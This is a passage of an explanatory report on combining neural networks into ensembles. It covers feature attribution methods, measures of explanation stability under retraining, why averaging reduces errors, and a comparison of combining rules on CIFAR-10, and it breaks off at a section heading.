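# Combining neural networks for accuracy and for stable explanations

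## What are ensembles, feature attributions and stable explanations?

An ensemble is a set of trained models that together produce one prediction, usually by averaging their outputs or by voting. Practitioners have built ensembles of neural networks for decades, mostly because an ensemble tends to make fewer errors than its members. More recent work also uses ensembles because they can make explanations more repeatable. Retraining a single network often changes the answer to which input features drove a prediction, even when the network's accuracy stays the same. Both uses depend on differences between networks trained on the same task.

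### From one network to an ensemble

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph or a row of a table, to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural network first computes one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 3, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "fox" become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding the same amount to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

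Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it computes its logits. The usual procedure, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of examples, computes how the error changes with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Many different settings of the weights give a low error, and the setting a training run reaches depends on its initial weights and the steps it took.

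*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) lists several sources of randomness in this procedure. The weights start at random values, the training data arrive in a shuffled order, data augmentation alters each example at random, and dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step. An engineer can repeat all of these exactly by fixing the seed of the random number generator. The paper also describes a small nondeterminism inside single operations, which produced an output difference of 0.003% in one test. Engineers can turn this nondeterminism on or off, but they can't control it with a seed.

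The training data may change too. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, use "random state" to mean everything a training pipeline needs to produce a model, including the training set and the random draws. Their experiments vary either the initial weights or the presence of a single training example. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, separate the sources of variation more finely. They train pools of 100 networks that differ only in initial weights, only in batch order or only in dropout pattern, plus a pool whose networks differ in all three.

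An ensemble combines the outputs of M such trained networks, called its members. Unweighted averaging takes the mean of the members' logits or probabilities, while majority vote picks the class that most members predict. The two methods can give different answers. For example, if three members put the probability of a loan default at 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, majority vote predicts default by two to one, but the mean is 0.40, so averaging predicts repayment. A deep ensemble is the common special case in which all members share one architecture, start from different seeds and have their outputs averaged. Black and colleagues propose selective ensembles, which make no prediction when the vote is too close.

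### Feature attribution

A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to a particular prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it relative to a baseline, a second input that represents the absence of whatever is being examined. The baseline might be a black picture for an image, or the average applicant for a loan applicant.

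For example, a bank's model might score loan applications on four features. The score is the logit for "repays" minus the logit for "defaults". To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, this example uses a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results to a constant.

| Feature | This applicant | Average applicant | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income (thousands) | 52 | 42 | +0.04 | +0.40 |
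| Existing debt (thousands) | 30 | 14 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| Years in current job | 2 | 6 | +0.10 | −0.40 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 0.25 | −0.80 | −0.60 |

Each feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. If the average applicant scores 1.00 (a 73% probability of repayment) and this applicant scores −0.40 (40%), the four contributions add up to exactly the difference of −1.40. Debt accounts for most of the decrease, while income raised the score.

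A neural network has no fixed weight per feature, so attribution methods need a substitute. The simplest is saliency, the gradient of the class score with respect to the input, $\partial S_c / \partial x_i$. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced it for image networks in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, arguing that a network behaves almost like a linear model close to any one image, with the gradient as its weights. Their maps use the gradient's magnitude, without its sign.

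Saliency is a narrower measure than the contribution column because it gives only the effect of one more unit of a feature. In the credit example the gradient is the weight column, which puts missed payments first and debt third, because a unit of debt is only a thousand. Partly for this reason, *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Ley, Tang and colleagues, 2023) rescales every feature to mean zero and variance one. The gradient can also be zero where a feature matters. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline input of 0.

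Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is one half. Multiplying it by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in output. Integrated gradients always sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

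SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived from the Shapley value of cooperative game theory, reveals the features one at a time, records how much each one moves the expected output when it appears, and averages over every possible order. With $N$ the set of $d$ features and $v(S)$ the expected output when only the features in $S$ have known values, this is

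$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Four features have only 16 subsets, but the number doubles with each new feature, so practical versions approximate the sum. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives the values in the contribution column above, as do integrated gradients with the average applicant as the baseline.

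Grad-CAM is specific to convolutional networks, the standard image architecture of the 2010s. Their layers produce grids of activations (feature maps) that record where in the picture some learned pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes the gradient of the class's logit with respect to each map in the last convolutional layer. It averages that gradient over all positions to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps, and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heat map (14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes) of the regions that raise the class's logit.

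Gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP values are linear, meaning that the attribution of an average of several outputs is the average of their attributions. Explaining an ensemble that averages logits therefore gives the same result as explaining each member's logit and averaging the explanations. This holds only if the quantity averaged is also the quantity explained, and researchers differ on which quantity to explain. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain the logit, while Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for an output between 0 and 1. The choice matters because a fall in the logit for "dog" can raise the probability of "cat" even if the logit for "cat" is unchanged.

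Sarpong and Commey call a model interpretable if a person can predict or audit its behaviour from its structure. They use attribution much more narrowly, to mean splitting one prediction into a list of numbers. Those numbers always depend on choices such as the baseline, and they are not causal effects without further assumptions. For example, the applicant cannot tell from the −0.80 for debt what would happen if they paid it off, which might also change other entries on the form.

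### Three kinds of stability

Researchers call an explanation stable in at least three senses, and a method can do well in one and badly in another.

Retraining stability, the main subject of this report, means that an explanation stays similar when the network is retrained but the input and attribution method stay the same. For example, if debt ranks first in the explanation for a bank's applicant, it should still rank first for that applicant after the bank retrains its model with another seed or a few new records.

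Stability under small input changes concerns the explanations of a single, fixed network. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) proposed a measure that compares an input with slightly perturbed copies that the network assigns to the same class, and takes the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that a network may process two nearly identical inputs quite differently, in which case their explanations should differ. They therefore also compare the change in the explanation with the change in the network's internal activations or logits.

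Explanation methods agree when they give similar explanations for the same network and input. A lack of agreement is called the disagreement problem, after *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). An example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows that methods can disagree even when each is computed correctly. The output is the smaller of two numbers, which are both 0 in the baseline and are 1 and 3 in the input. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one along the whole path from baseline to input. The Shapley calculation gives each number half, because the output rises only when the last number changes, and either number can be last. This disagreement does not come from retraining, and an ensemble of identical networks would show exactly the same one.

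Retraining stability has a vocabulary of its own. The Rashomon set, a name that goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman's "Rashomon effect" of 2001, contains all models whose performance lies within a chosen margin of the best. With $L$ the loss and $L^*$ its lowest value among the models $\mathcal{F}$ under consideration,

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \}$$

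Nobody can enumerate this set for a neural network, so Apicella and colleagues approximate it by training a pool of networks and keeping those whose accuracy comes within the margin, which they vary from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. Ley and colleagues define their set by how the networks were trained, and include those that differ only in the random seed.

Predictive multiplicity means that equally accurate models give different predictions for the same input. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) measures it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of inputs whose prediction changes under at least one competing model, and discrepancy is the largest share changed by any single competing model. If one competing model reverses the bank's decisions on applicants 1 and 2 out of ten, and another reverses only the decision on applicant 3, ambiguity is 30% and discrepancy is 20%. Models can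 also make the same decision based on different features, which counting conflicting predictions does not detect.

### Measuring how similar two attributions are

Suppose the bank adds a fifth feature, the age of the applicant's account, and trains two neural networks that differ only in their seed. Both start from an average score of 1.00 and both turn the applicant down, with these attributions:

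| Feature | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.40 | −0.50 |
| Debt | −0.80 | −0.40 |
| Years in job | −0.30 | −0.05 |
| Missed payments | −0.60 | −0.90 |
| Account age | +0.10 | +0.20 |

Top-k agreement is the share of the k most important features that the two lists have in common. Importance usually means the absolute size of the attribution. For k = 3, both lists contain debt, missed payments and income, so the agreement is 3/3, or 1. For k = 2, network A's list contains debt and missed payments and network B's contains missed payments and income, so the agreement is 1/2.

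Top-k agreement ignores the direction of an effect, and here income counts for the applicant in one network and against the applicant in the other. Sign agreement counts only shared features with matching signs, which gives 2/3 for k = 3. Signed-set agreement is stricter. Ley and colleagues define it as 1 if the two top-k sets contain the same features with the same signs, in any order, and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 here. Averaged over many applicants, it estimates how often a person's main reasons and their signs would all stay the same after a switch of model.

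Spearman's rank correlation uses all the features. It ranks them within each attribution, takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each feature, and computes, for $n$ features without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result, ρ, ranges from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for the same order, with 0 meaning no relation. Ranked by absolute size, the features are in the order debt, missed payments, income, years, account age for network A, and missed payments, income, debt, account age, years for network B. The squared differences in rank sum to 8, so ρ is 0.6. If the features are ranked by signed value instead, from most favourable to least, the squared differences sum to 16 and ρ drops to 0.2. Both conventions are legitimate, so a published correlation is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

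The overlap between top-k sets also depends on the number of features. Two random sets of k features out of d share a fraction k/d of their members on average, which is 0.6 for k = 3 and d = 5. Ley and colleagues use k = 5 on a version of the Adult Income dataset with six features, where any two top-5 sets must share at least four, and on a credit dataset with 90 features, where the average chance overlap is about 0.06. Top-5 figures from the two datasets therefore cannot be compared directly.

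These measures are awkward for images because shifting a heat map by one pixel can change many of its top pixels, even though a viewer sees the same shape in the same place. Black and colleagues therefore also report structural similarity (SSIM), a measure from image processing. SSIM compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark within a small window that moves across both images, then averages the results over all positions. Identical images score 1.

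### Stability is not faithfulness

None of these measures tests whether an attribution is right. A method that ignored the network and attributed every decision to income would score a perfect 1 on top-k agreement after any amount of retraining, but it would be worthless because it lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation represents what the model actually does. Agarwal and colleagues treat faithfulness as the purpose of an explanation and conclude that explanations should vary where the model's behaviour varies. Their argument concerns neighbouring inputs, but it also applies to retraining. If higher income raises network A's output and lowers network B's, faithful attributions for the two networks must disagree.

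Faithfulness is much harder to measure than stability. A common test alters the pixels with the highest attributions and measures how far the class score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the score might fall only because the altered image looks unlike anything in the training data. They found no empirical test that could distinguish errors in the model from errors in the attribution method, so they turned to formal requirements instead.

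One of those requirements helps interpret retraining experiments. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give identical results for two networks that compute the same output for every input, even if their weights differ. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, produces such a pair. Exact gradients and integrated gradients both meet this requirement. So if integrated gradients with a fixed baseline change after retraining, the new network must compute a different function from the old one, even if both return the same class for every applicant the bank has ever seen.

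## Why does combining networks reduce errors?

Combining networks can reduce errors when the networks make different mistakes. How much it helps depends on how those mistakes are distributed across the inputs, and in unlucky cases combining increases errors. Majority voting illustrates this with little mathematics.

### Voting

Suppose three classifiers are each right on 80% of inputs and err independently, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by another. The majority vote is right when all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which happens on 89.6% of inputs. Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 20% to 10.4%.

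Real classifiers tend to fail on the same hard inputs, and then the gain shrinks. Independence isn't the best case either. In a two-class task, three classifiers with 80% accuracy can produce any of these results:

| How the errors fall | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| All three err on the same inputs | 80% |
| They err independently | 89.6% |
| No input has more than one member wrong | 100% |
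| Every input with an error has exactly two members wrong | 70% |

In the last row, the members disagree often, but the majority is wrong each time they do. With weaker members, the vote can be wrong on every input. This happens if three members are each right on a different third of the inputs, because two wrong members then always outvote the right one.

So we can't determine how much voting will improve accuracy just by counting disagreements. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) proves that this holds for every combination rule, because the difference between the members' average error rate and the ensemble's error rate depends on the true labels.

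### Averaging numbers

Averaging has a guarantee that voting lacks, provided that squared error is the measure. Let member $i$ predict $q_i$, let $\bar q$ be the mean of the M predictions, and let $y$ be the true value. The squared error of each member then expands into three terms:

$$(q_i - y)^2 = (q_i - \bar q)^2 + 2(q_i - \bar q)(\bar q - y) + (\bar q - y)^2$$

Now average over the members. The middle term vanishes, because deviations from a mean sum to zero. Rearranging the rest gives the ambiguity decomposition, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in the mid-1990s:

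$$(\bar q - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (q_i - y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i (q_i - \bar q)^2$$

The squared error of the networks' average prediction equals the average of their individual squared errors minus the variance of their predictions. For example, if the target is 1 and three networks predict 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, their squared errors average 0.067 and the variance of their predictions is 0.027. Their average prediction is 0.8, which has a squared error of 0.040.

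Since the spread can't be negative, the error of the mean is never larger than the members' average error. It can be larger than the best member's error, as it is here, where the third prediction was exact. More spread doesn't necessarily make the mean more accurate. Predictions of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 have four times the spread (0.107), but the spread and the members' average error both rise by 0.08, the latter to 0.147, so the error of the mean is still 0.040.

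The decomposition describes one set of trained members. To see what adding members does, consider how the predictions for one input vary over repeated training. Suppose each member's prediction has variance $s^2$ and any two have correlation $r$. The variance of the mean contains M variances and M(M − 1) covariances, all divided by M²:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar q) = \frac{M s^2 + M(M-1)\, r s^2}{M^2} = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

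With a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 60% of a single network's and ten reduce it to 55%, but it never falls below 50%, however many members there are. For any correlation, M members achieve 1 − 1/M of the reduction from an infinite ensemble, so five achieve 80% of it. This is consistent with the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), which describes five members as common, with diminishing returns beyond that.

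The members of a deep ensemble are correlated because they all learn from the same training set, even though their seeds are independent. A large ensemble therefore averages away the variation due to the seeds but keeps the variation due to the particular data, which is the $s^2 r$ that remains for large M. (The same formula applies to attributions, and a later section gives the measurements.) Averaging also leaves the bias, which is the error of the average prediction over all possible training runs. If every network of some architecture tends to underestimate the same value, their mean will too.

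### Averaging probabilities

Classification networks usually train on log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is −ln p when the network gives the true class a probability p. The curve of −ln p is convex: a straight line between any two of its points lies above it. By Jensen's inequality, the value of a convex function at a mean is never more than the mean of its values:

$$-\ln\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i\Bigr) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_i \bigl(-\ln p_i\bigr)$$

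On any input, averaging the members' probabilities can't give a worse log loss than the members have on average. For example, if two members assign the true class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their log losses are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. The averaged probability is 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.693.

Accuracy has no such guarantee because it depends only on which class has the highest probability. It jumps when that class changes, so it isn't convex. Suppose the borrower in the earlier example, with default probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, does default. Two of the three members were right, but their average of 0.40 was wrong, even though its log loss of 0.92 is better than the members' average log loss of 1.17. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) mention a more extreme case in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. Averaging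 models that guess at random lowers the log loss, but the result is still a random guess.

Wood and colleagues put these results into one framework. For squared error, log loss and a broad family of related losses, they prove that

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{noise} + \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}$$

where noise is the error that no model could avoid and diversity is the members' expected spread around the combined prediction. The equation requires a rule of combination that matches the loss. For squared error this is the ordinary mean. For log loss it is the normalised geometric mean of the probabilities, which is the same as averaging the logits. With averaged probabilities the ensemble still never does worse than its members on average, but the last term then depends on the true label and no longer measures disagreement alone.

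If all members share one architecture and training procedure, the diversity equals the amount by which the ensemble's variance falls below a single member's, which is $s^2(1-r)(1-1/M)$ in the correlation formula. This diversity can't exceed the members' variance and doesn't reduce their bias. An ensemble of different model families can also reduce bias, because their systematic errors may partly cancel.

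Two of their experiments show how the terms trade off. One predicted house prices with ensembles of regression trees built by bagging, which trains each member on a random resample of the data. As the ensembles grew, average bias and variance stayed constant and diversity rose, so diversity accounted for the whole improvement. The other compared bagged ensembles of small networks (20 hidden units each) and larger ones (100 each) at recognising handwritten digits. The small networks were considerably more diverse, but the ensemble of larger networks had the lower loss because its members had less bias and variance. Wood and colleagues conclude that maximising diversity is the wrong goal, since it is only one of several terms that change together.

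### Where deep networks get their diversity

Bagging makes its members differ by changing the data each one is trained on. In a deep ensemble, only the random seed changes, and it isn't obvious that this makes the members' predictions differ enough to be useful.

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, studied this question using the loss landscape, the surface that assigns a loss to every setting of the weights. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared the solutions reached from different random seeds. The weight vectors of two solutions were almost orthogonal, meaning they had essentially no direction in common. Since networks with different weights can still compute the same function, the researchers also compared predictions, which differed much more between seeds than between stages of one training run.

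They then tested whether sampling many networks near a single solution would give the same diversity with less computation. They stepped in random directions from the trained weights, applied dropout, and drew weights from bell-shaped distributions fitted to the last part of training. The samples could lie quite far from the original weights, but their predictions stayed similar. On photographs of house numbers, which are unlike anything in CIFAR-10, the average divergence between predictions was 0.384 for independently trained networks, 0.155 for random steps, and 0.034 for the simplest bell-shaped distribution (0 means identical predictions).

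Networks with equally low loss can compute different functions, whether or not a high-loss barrier lies between them. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* repeats the common summary that such barriers separate the solutions, which is true along a straight line between them. But Fort and colleagues also followed curved paths on which accuracy stayed fairly constant from one solution to the other while the predictions changed.

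The initial weights contributed more of the diversity than the order of the training batches when each was varied separately. Even independently initialised networks disagreed less often than they would if their errors were independent, so the 89.6% in the voting example is optimistic for real networks with 80% accuracy.

More recent evidence comes from BatchEnsemble, an ensemble method whose members barely differed when tested. It saves memory by having all members share one weight matrix per layer, which each member rescales with its own small set of factors. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. A single network reached 94.1% accuracy, the deep ensemble 95.2% and BatchEnsemble 93.8%. The divergence between members was 0.037 in the deep ensemble and 0.002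 in BatchEnsemble. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members had nearly identical weights and almost never disagreed. The comparison shows that an ensemble without diversity gains nothing. It doesn't settle how BatchEnsemble performs at scale, because the method's inventors had reported better results with larger networks and longer training, and Zamyatin and colleagues did not repeat their exact setup.

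### Networks that learn different features

Allen-Zhu and Li ask how the networks differ. They start with ten ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-100, the 100-class version of CIFAR. All ten fit the training data perfectly and have nearly the same test accuracy, with a mean of 71.7% and a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Yet averaging their outputs raises accuracy to 76.9%. Size doesn't explain the gain, because training the sum of ten networks as one large model gave only 68.9%.

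They propose that real data have a "multi-view" structure, in which any one of several features is enough to identify a class. A car, for example, can be recognised by its headlights, wheels or windows. Most photographs of cars show all of these, but one taken from the front may not show the wheels.

Their simplest model has two classes and four features. Features 1 and 2 indicate class A, and features 3 and 4 indicate class B. In 80% of examples, both features of the correct class are present at full strength. In 10% only the first is, and in the remaining 10% only the second. Every example also contains one feature from the wrong class at a tenth of full strength.

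At first, the network quickly learns one feature for each class, and which one depends on the random initial weights. This is enough to correctly classify 90% of the training examples: all those with both features, and half of those with only one. Once the network classifies an example correctly by a wide margin, that example has almost no influence on further training. The other 10% are too few to teach the network the missing features, so it then memorises those examples by their random noise. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training data and 90% on new data.

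A network trained from another seed may learn the other feature. If each network is equally likely to learn either feature, independently of the others, the chance that all M networks learn the same feature for class A is $2^{1-M}$, which is about 6% for five networks and 0.2% for ten. Averaging works because the networks that learned the relevant feature give a high score, while the others respond at most to the weak trace. Suppose four of ten networks recognise the only class A feature in an image and each give A a score of 1, while the other six each give class B a score of 0.1. The average scores are 0.4 for A and 0.06 for B, so averaging correctly chooses A, although a majority vote would choose B.

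For a two-layer convolutional network and data of this kind with many classes, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a single network errs on about half of the examples that lack a feature, while an average over enough networks errs on at most 1% of that group's share of the data. The theorem depends on the stylised data, so the question is whether real images resemble them. Three of their experiments suggest that they do:

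- Heat maps for ten ResNet-34 networks showed them identifying the same cars by different parts of the picture.
- When networks received only an eighth of the channels from an intermediate layer of a trained ResNet, the accuracy of single networks fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but that of their ensemble fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%.
- Networks trained to reproduce an ensemble's averaged output, a technique called knowledge distillation, should already have learned most of the features. Averaging ten of these gained only 2.0 points, compared with 5.2 for the ordinary networks.

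If this account is right, it also explains why attributions change with the random seed. When one network recognises a car by its wheels and another recognises the same car by its headlights, their explanations should differ.

Allen-Zhu and Li present their account as an alternative to variance reduction, partly because the networks' test accuracies vary so little. Similar accuracies don't rule out variance reduction, because the variance formula concerns predictions for individual inputs, and two networks can both be right on 72% of images while disagreeing about many of them. Allen-Zhu and Li's better evidence comes from synthetic data with bell-shaped input distributions and no multi-view structure, where averaging reduced the variance of the predictions but did not improve accuracy. Lower variance is therefore not enough to improve accuracy, and averaging must also give the correct class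 the highest score.

### When more diversity makes things worse

If an ensemble works because its members differ, it seems natural to train them to differ. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* on 574 ensembles, most with four members. They trained the members jointly and added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement, using four measures of disagreement.

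The effect of rewarding diversity depended on the size of the networks. It improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks, as classical theory would suggest. With large networks such as ResNet-18, it harmed 61% of 134 ensembles and made no significant difference to another 29%. Penalising diversity left 74% of the large-network ensembles as good as before or better. On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, an ordinary ensemble of three networks reached 71.5% accuracy. A moderate reward for diversity lowered this to 71.1%, and a strong one lowered it to 70.2%.

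Their explanation is that most predictions of a strong network are both confident and correct, and disagreement can only make those predictions worse. If four members each give the true class a probability of 0.98, the ensemble's log loss is 0.02. Making the members more diverse means lowering at least one of these probabilities, and if one drops to 0.60, the loss rises to 0.12. A training procedure could limit the extra diversity to inputs that the ensemble gets wrong only if it could already detect every error. Abe and colleagues found that most of the added disagreement was on images that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly. The explanation also implies that large networks that predict numbers should not have this problem, since one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, and in their experiments such ensembles did benefit from added diversity.

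In these experiments, increasing diversity made the individual networks worse. To study diversity without this effect, Abe and colleagues also built over 1,000 ensembles from networks that others had trained independently, mixing architectures of similar quality. When their members performed equally well, mixed ensembles were slightly better than ensembles of one architecture. But the best ensembles overall consisted of the strongest networks, which made nearly identical predictions. By contrast, the best random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, was also the most diverse.

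In practice, this is in tension with the ambiguity decomposition, under which slightly worse members could still make a better ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, describe the value of explicit diversity methods as debated and examine a milder intervention. Engineers usually choose training settings that suit a single network and reuse them for every member. Fredsgaard and Schmidt instead chose the settings that gave the best ensemble, on four tasks with images, molecular graphs, tables and text.

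On three of the four tasks, the ensemble worked best with weaker weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, than a single network did. Using the ensemble's best setting reduced the error rate from 19.2% to 18.5% on the graphs and from 3.31% to 3.16% on the tables, with no significant change on the images and none on the text. Choosing when to stop training by the ensemble's performance, instead of each member's, helped more consistently and led to longer training. With longer training, the members' own error rates improved, but their diversity fell on the tables, rose on the text and hardly changed on the images and graphs.

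## Which way of combining networks is most accurate?

When networks share an architecture and have all trained equally well, the plain average of their outputs is about as accurate as any other rule researchers have tried. Majority vote is usually slightly less accurate. The choice of rule matters much more when some members are weak or their scores are on different scales. In those cases, an unsuitable rule can make the ensemble considerably less accurate than its best member.

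### The rules

Averaging logits and averaging probabilities usually give the same class, but a very confident network has more influence on an average of logits. Suppose three networks give probabilities of 0.999, 0.10 and 0.10 that a loan will default. The mean probability is 0.40, so averaging probabilities predicts repayment. With two classes, the difference between a network's logits is ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 6.9, −2.2 and −2.2 here. The mean is 0.84, or a probability of 0.70, so averaging logits predicts default. The results differ because one of M networks can change the mean probability by at most 1/M but can change the mean logit by any amount.

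A majority vote ignores confidence. A weighted vote gives more weight to more accurate members. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that if the members of a two-class ensemble err independently, the most accurate weights are the log-odds of each member's accuracy, ln(p/(1 − p)). A member with 90% accuracy then has a weight of 2.20 and one with 60% accuracy has a weight of 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker members to outvote the stronger one. This rule gives too much weight to networks that make the same mistakes, because it counts the same evidence several times.

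Likelihood-weighted averaging treats each member as a hypothesis about the data. Ju, Bibaut and van der Laan (2017), in *The Relative Performance of Ensemble Methods with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, call it the Bayes optimal classifier. It weights member $j$ by the product of the probabilities that the member gives to the true labels of $n$ validation examples, which depends on the member's mean log loss $\bar\ell_j$:

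$$w_j \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_j(y_i \mid x_i) = e^{-n\bar\ell_j}$$

The factor $n$ turns small differences in loss into enormous differences in weight. On 5,000 validation images, a member whose mean log loss is 0.01 lower than another's gets $e^{50}$ times the weight, or about 5 × 10²¹. Ju and colleagues found that one network took nearly all the weight in every experiment, so the rule amounted to picking a single member. Hauptvogel and Igel (2024), in *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles*, explain that this is a poor basis for an ensemble because the weights express how likely each member is to be the one correct model. With more data, the weight concentrates on a single member, even if an average of several would make fewer errors.

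A simpler method is to use only the network with the lowest log loss or error rate on the validation set.

Stacking learns the weights from predictions on data that the members did not train on. The Super Learner splits the training data into several parts and trains every member once for each part, leaving that part out. It records the members' logits $z_j(x_i)$ for the examples they have not seen, then chooses the weights that minimise the log loss of the combination:

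$$\hat a = \arg\min_a \sum_i -\ln\,\mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_{j=1}^{M} a_j\, z_j(x_i)\Bigr)_{y_i}$$

Training deep networks this often takes a lot of compute, so Ju and colleagues used one fixed validation set instead. The rule has only M weights to learn and the problem is convex, so an optimiser finds the best weights quickly. Equal weights are among the candidates, so stacking can be less accurate than averaging the logits only if its weights fit the validation data better than new data, or if a lower log loss doesn't bring higher accuracy.

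Greedy ensemble selection also uses validation data, repeatedly adding whichever trained model most improves the ensemble's score on that data. *HAPEns* (2026) describes selection after training as a common part of automated machine learning systems, particularly for tabular data.

### The 2017 comparison on CIFAR-10

Ju and colleagues compared averaging, voting, weighting by likelihood, picking the best member and the Super Learner on CIFAR-10. They used 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The networks are dated, so the differences between the combining rules are more informative than the accuracies. In the table, "average" means averaging the networks' outputs before the softmax.

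| Members | Best member | Majority vote | Average | Super Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ResNet-110s | 93.99% | 95.10% | 95.42% | 95.42% |
| Four ResNet-8s | 88.20% | 90.00% | 90.68% | 90.73% |
| One ResNet-8 saved at four stages of training | 86.59% | 84.85% | 86.11% | 86.79% |
| Mixed architectures (VGG and several ResNets) | 93.99% | 94.33% | 94.56% | 94.75% |
| Mixed architectures plus five weak GoogLeNets | 93.99% | 87.20% | 90.01% | 94.77% |
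| Every network in the study | 93.99% | 94.10% | 94.44% | 95.02% |

An accuracy of 95% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of √(0.95 × 0.05 / 10,000), or 0.22 percentage points, and an accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.30 points. If two accuracies came from separate sets of test images, they would have to differ by about 0.6 points (at 95%) or 0.8 points (at 90%) for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Averaging beats the best member by 1.43 points for the ResNet-110s and 2.48 points for the ResNet-8s, well beyond these margins. It beats voting by 0.32 and 0.68 points, which is within them.

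That test is too strict for comparing rules, because all the rules were tested on the same images. Whether a lead is significant depends on how many images exactly one of the two rules gets right. Averaging's lead of 32 images over voting for the ResNet-110s is significant at the 5% level if there are fewer than about 270 such images. Ju and colleagues don't report the number, but two rules that combine the same four networks probably differ on fewer. The Super Learner's lead over averaging for the ResNet-8s is only five images. Even if no other images separated the two rules, chance would produce such a one-sided result one time in 16. Ju and colleagues also trained each set of networks only once, so their figures don't show how much the ranking would vary with retraining.

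The differences between methods were by far the largest when the ensemble included weak networks. Each GoogLeNet was about 83% accurate, and the five of them made up at least half of the ensemble. Adding them lowered accuracy by 4.55 points for averaging and 7.13 points for voting, but hardly changed the Super Learner's accuracy. Combining the saved stages of a single ResNet-8 caused the same problem on a smaller scale. The earlier stages were only 78% to 82% accurate, and both voting and averaging did worse than the final network alone.

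In the last experiment by Ju and colleagues, giving the Super Learner extra candidate networks brought no visible benefit. With every network available, it reached 95.02% accuracy, while a plain average of four of those networks, the ResNet-110s, had reached 95.42%. The gap of 40 images may be chance, but the result doesn't support the paper's recommendation to give the Super Learner as many candidates as possible.

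### An over-confident network or a second softmax?

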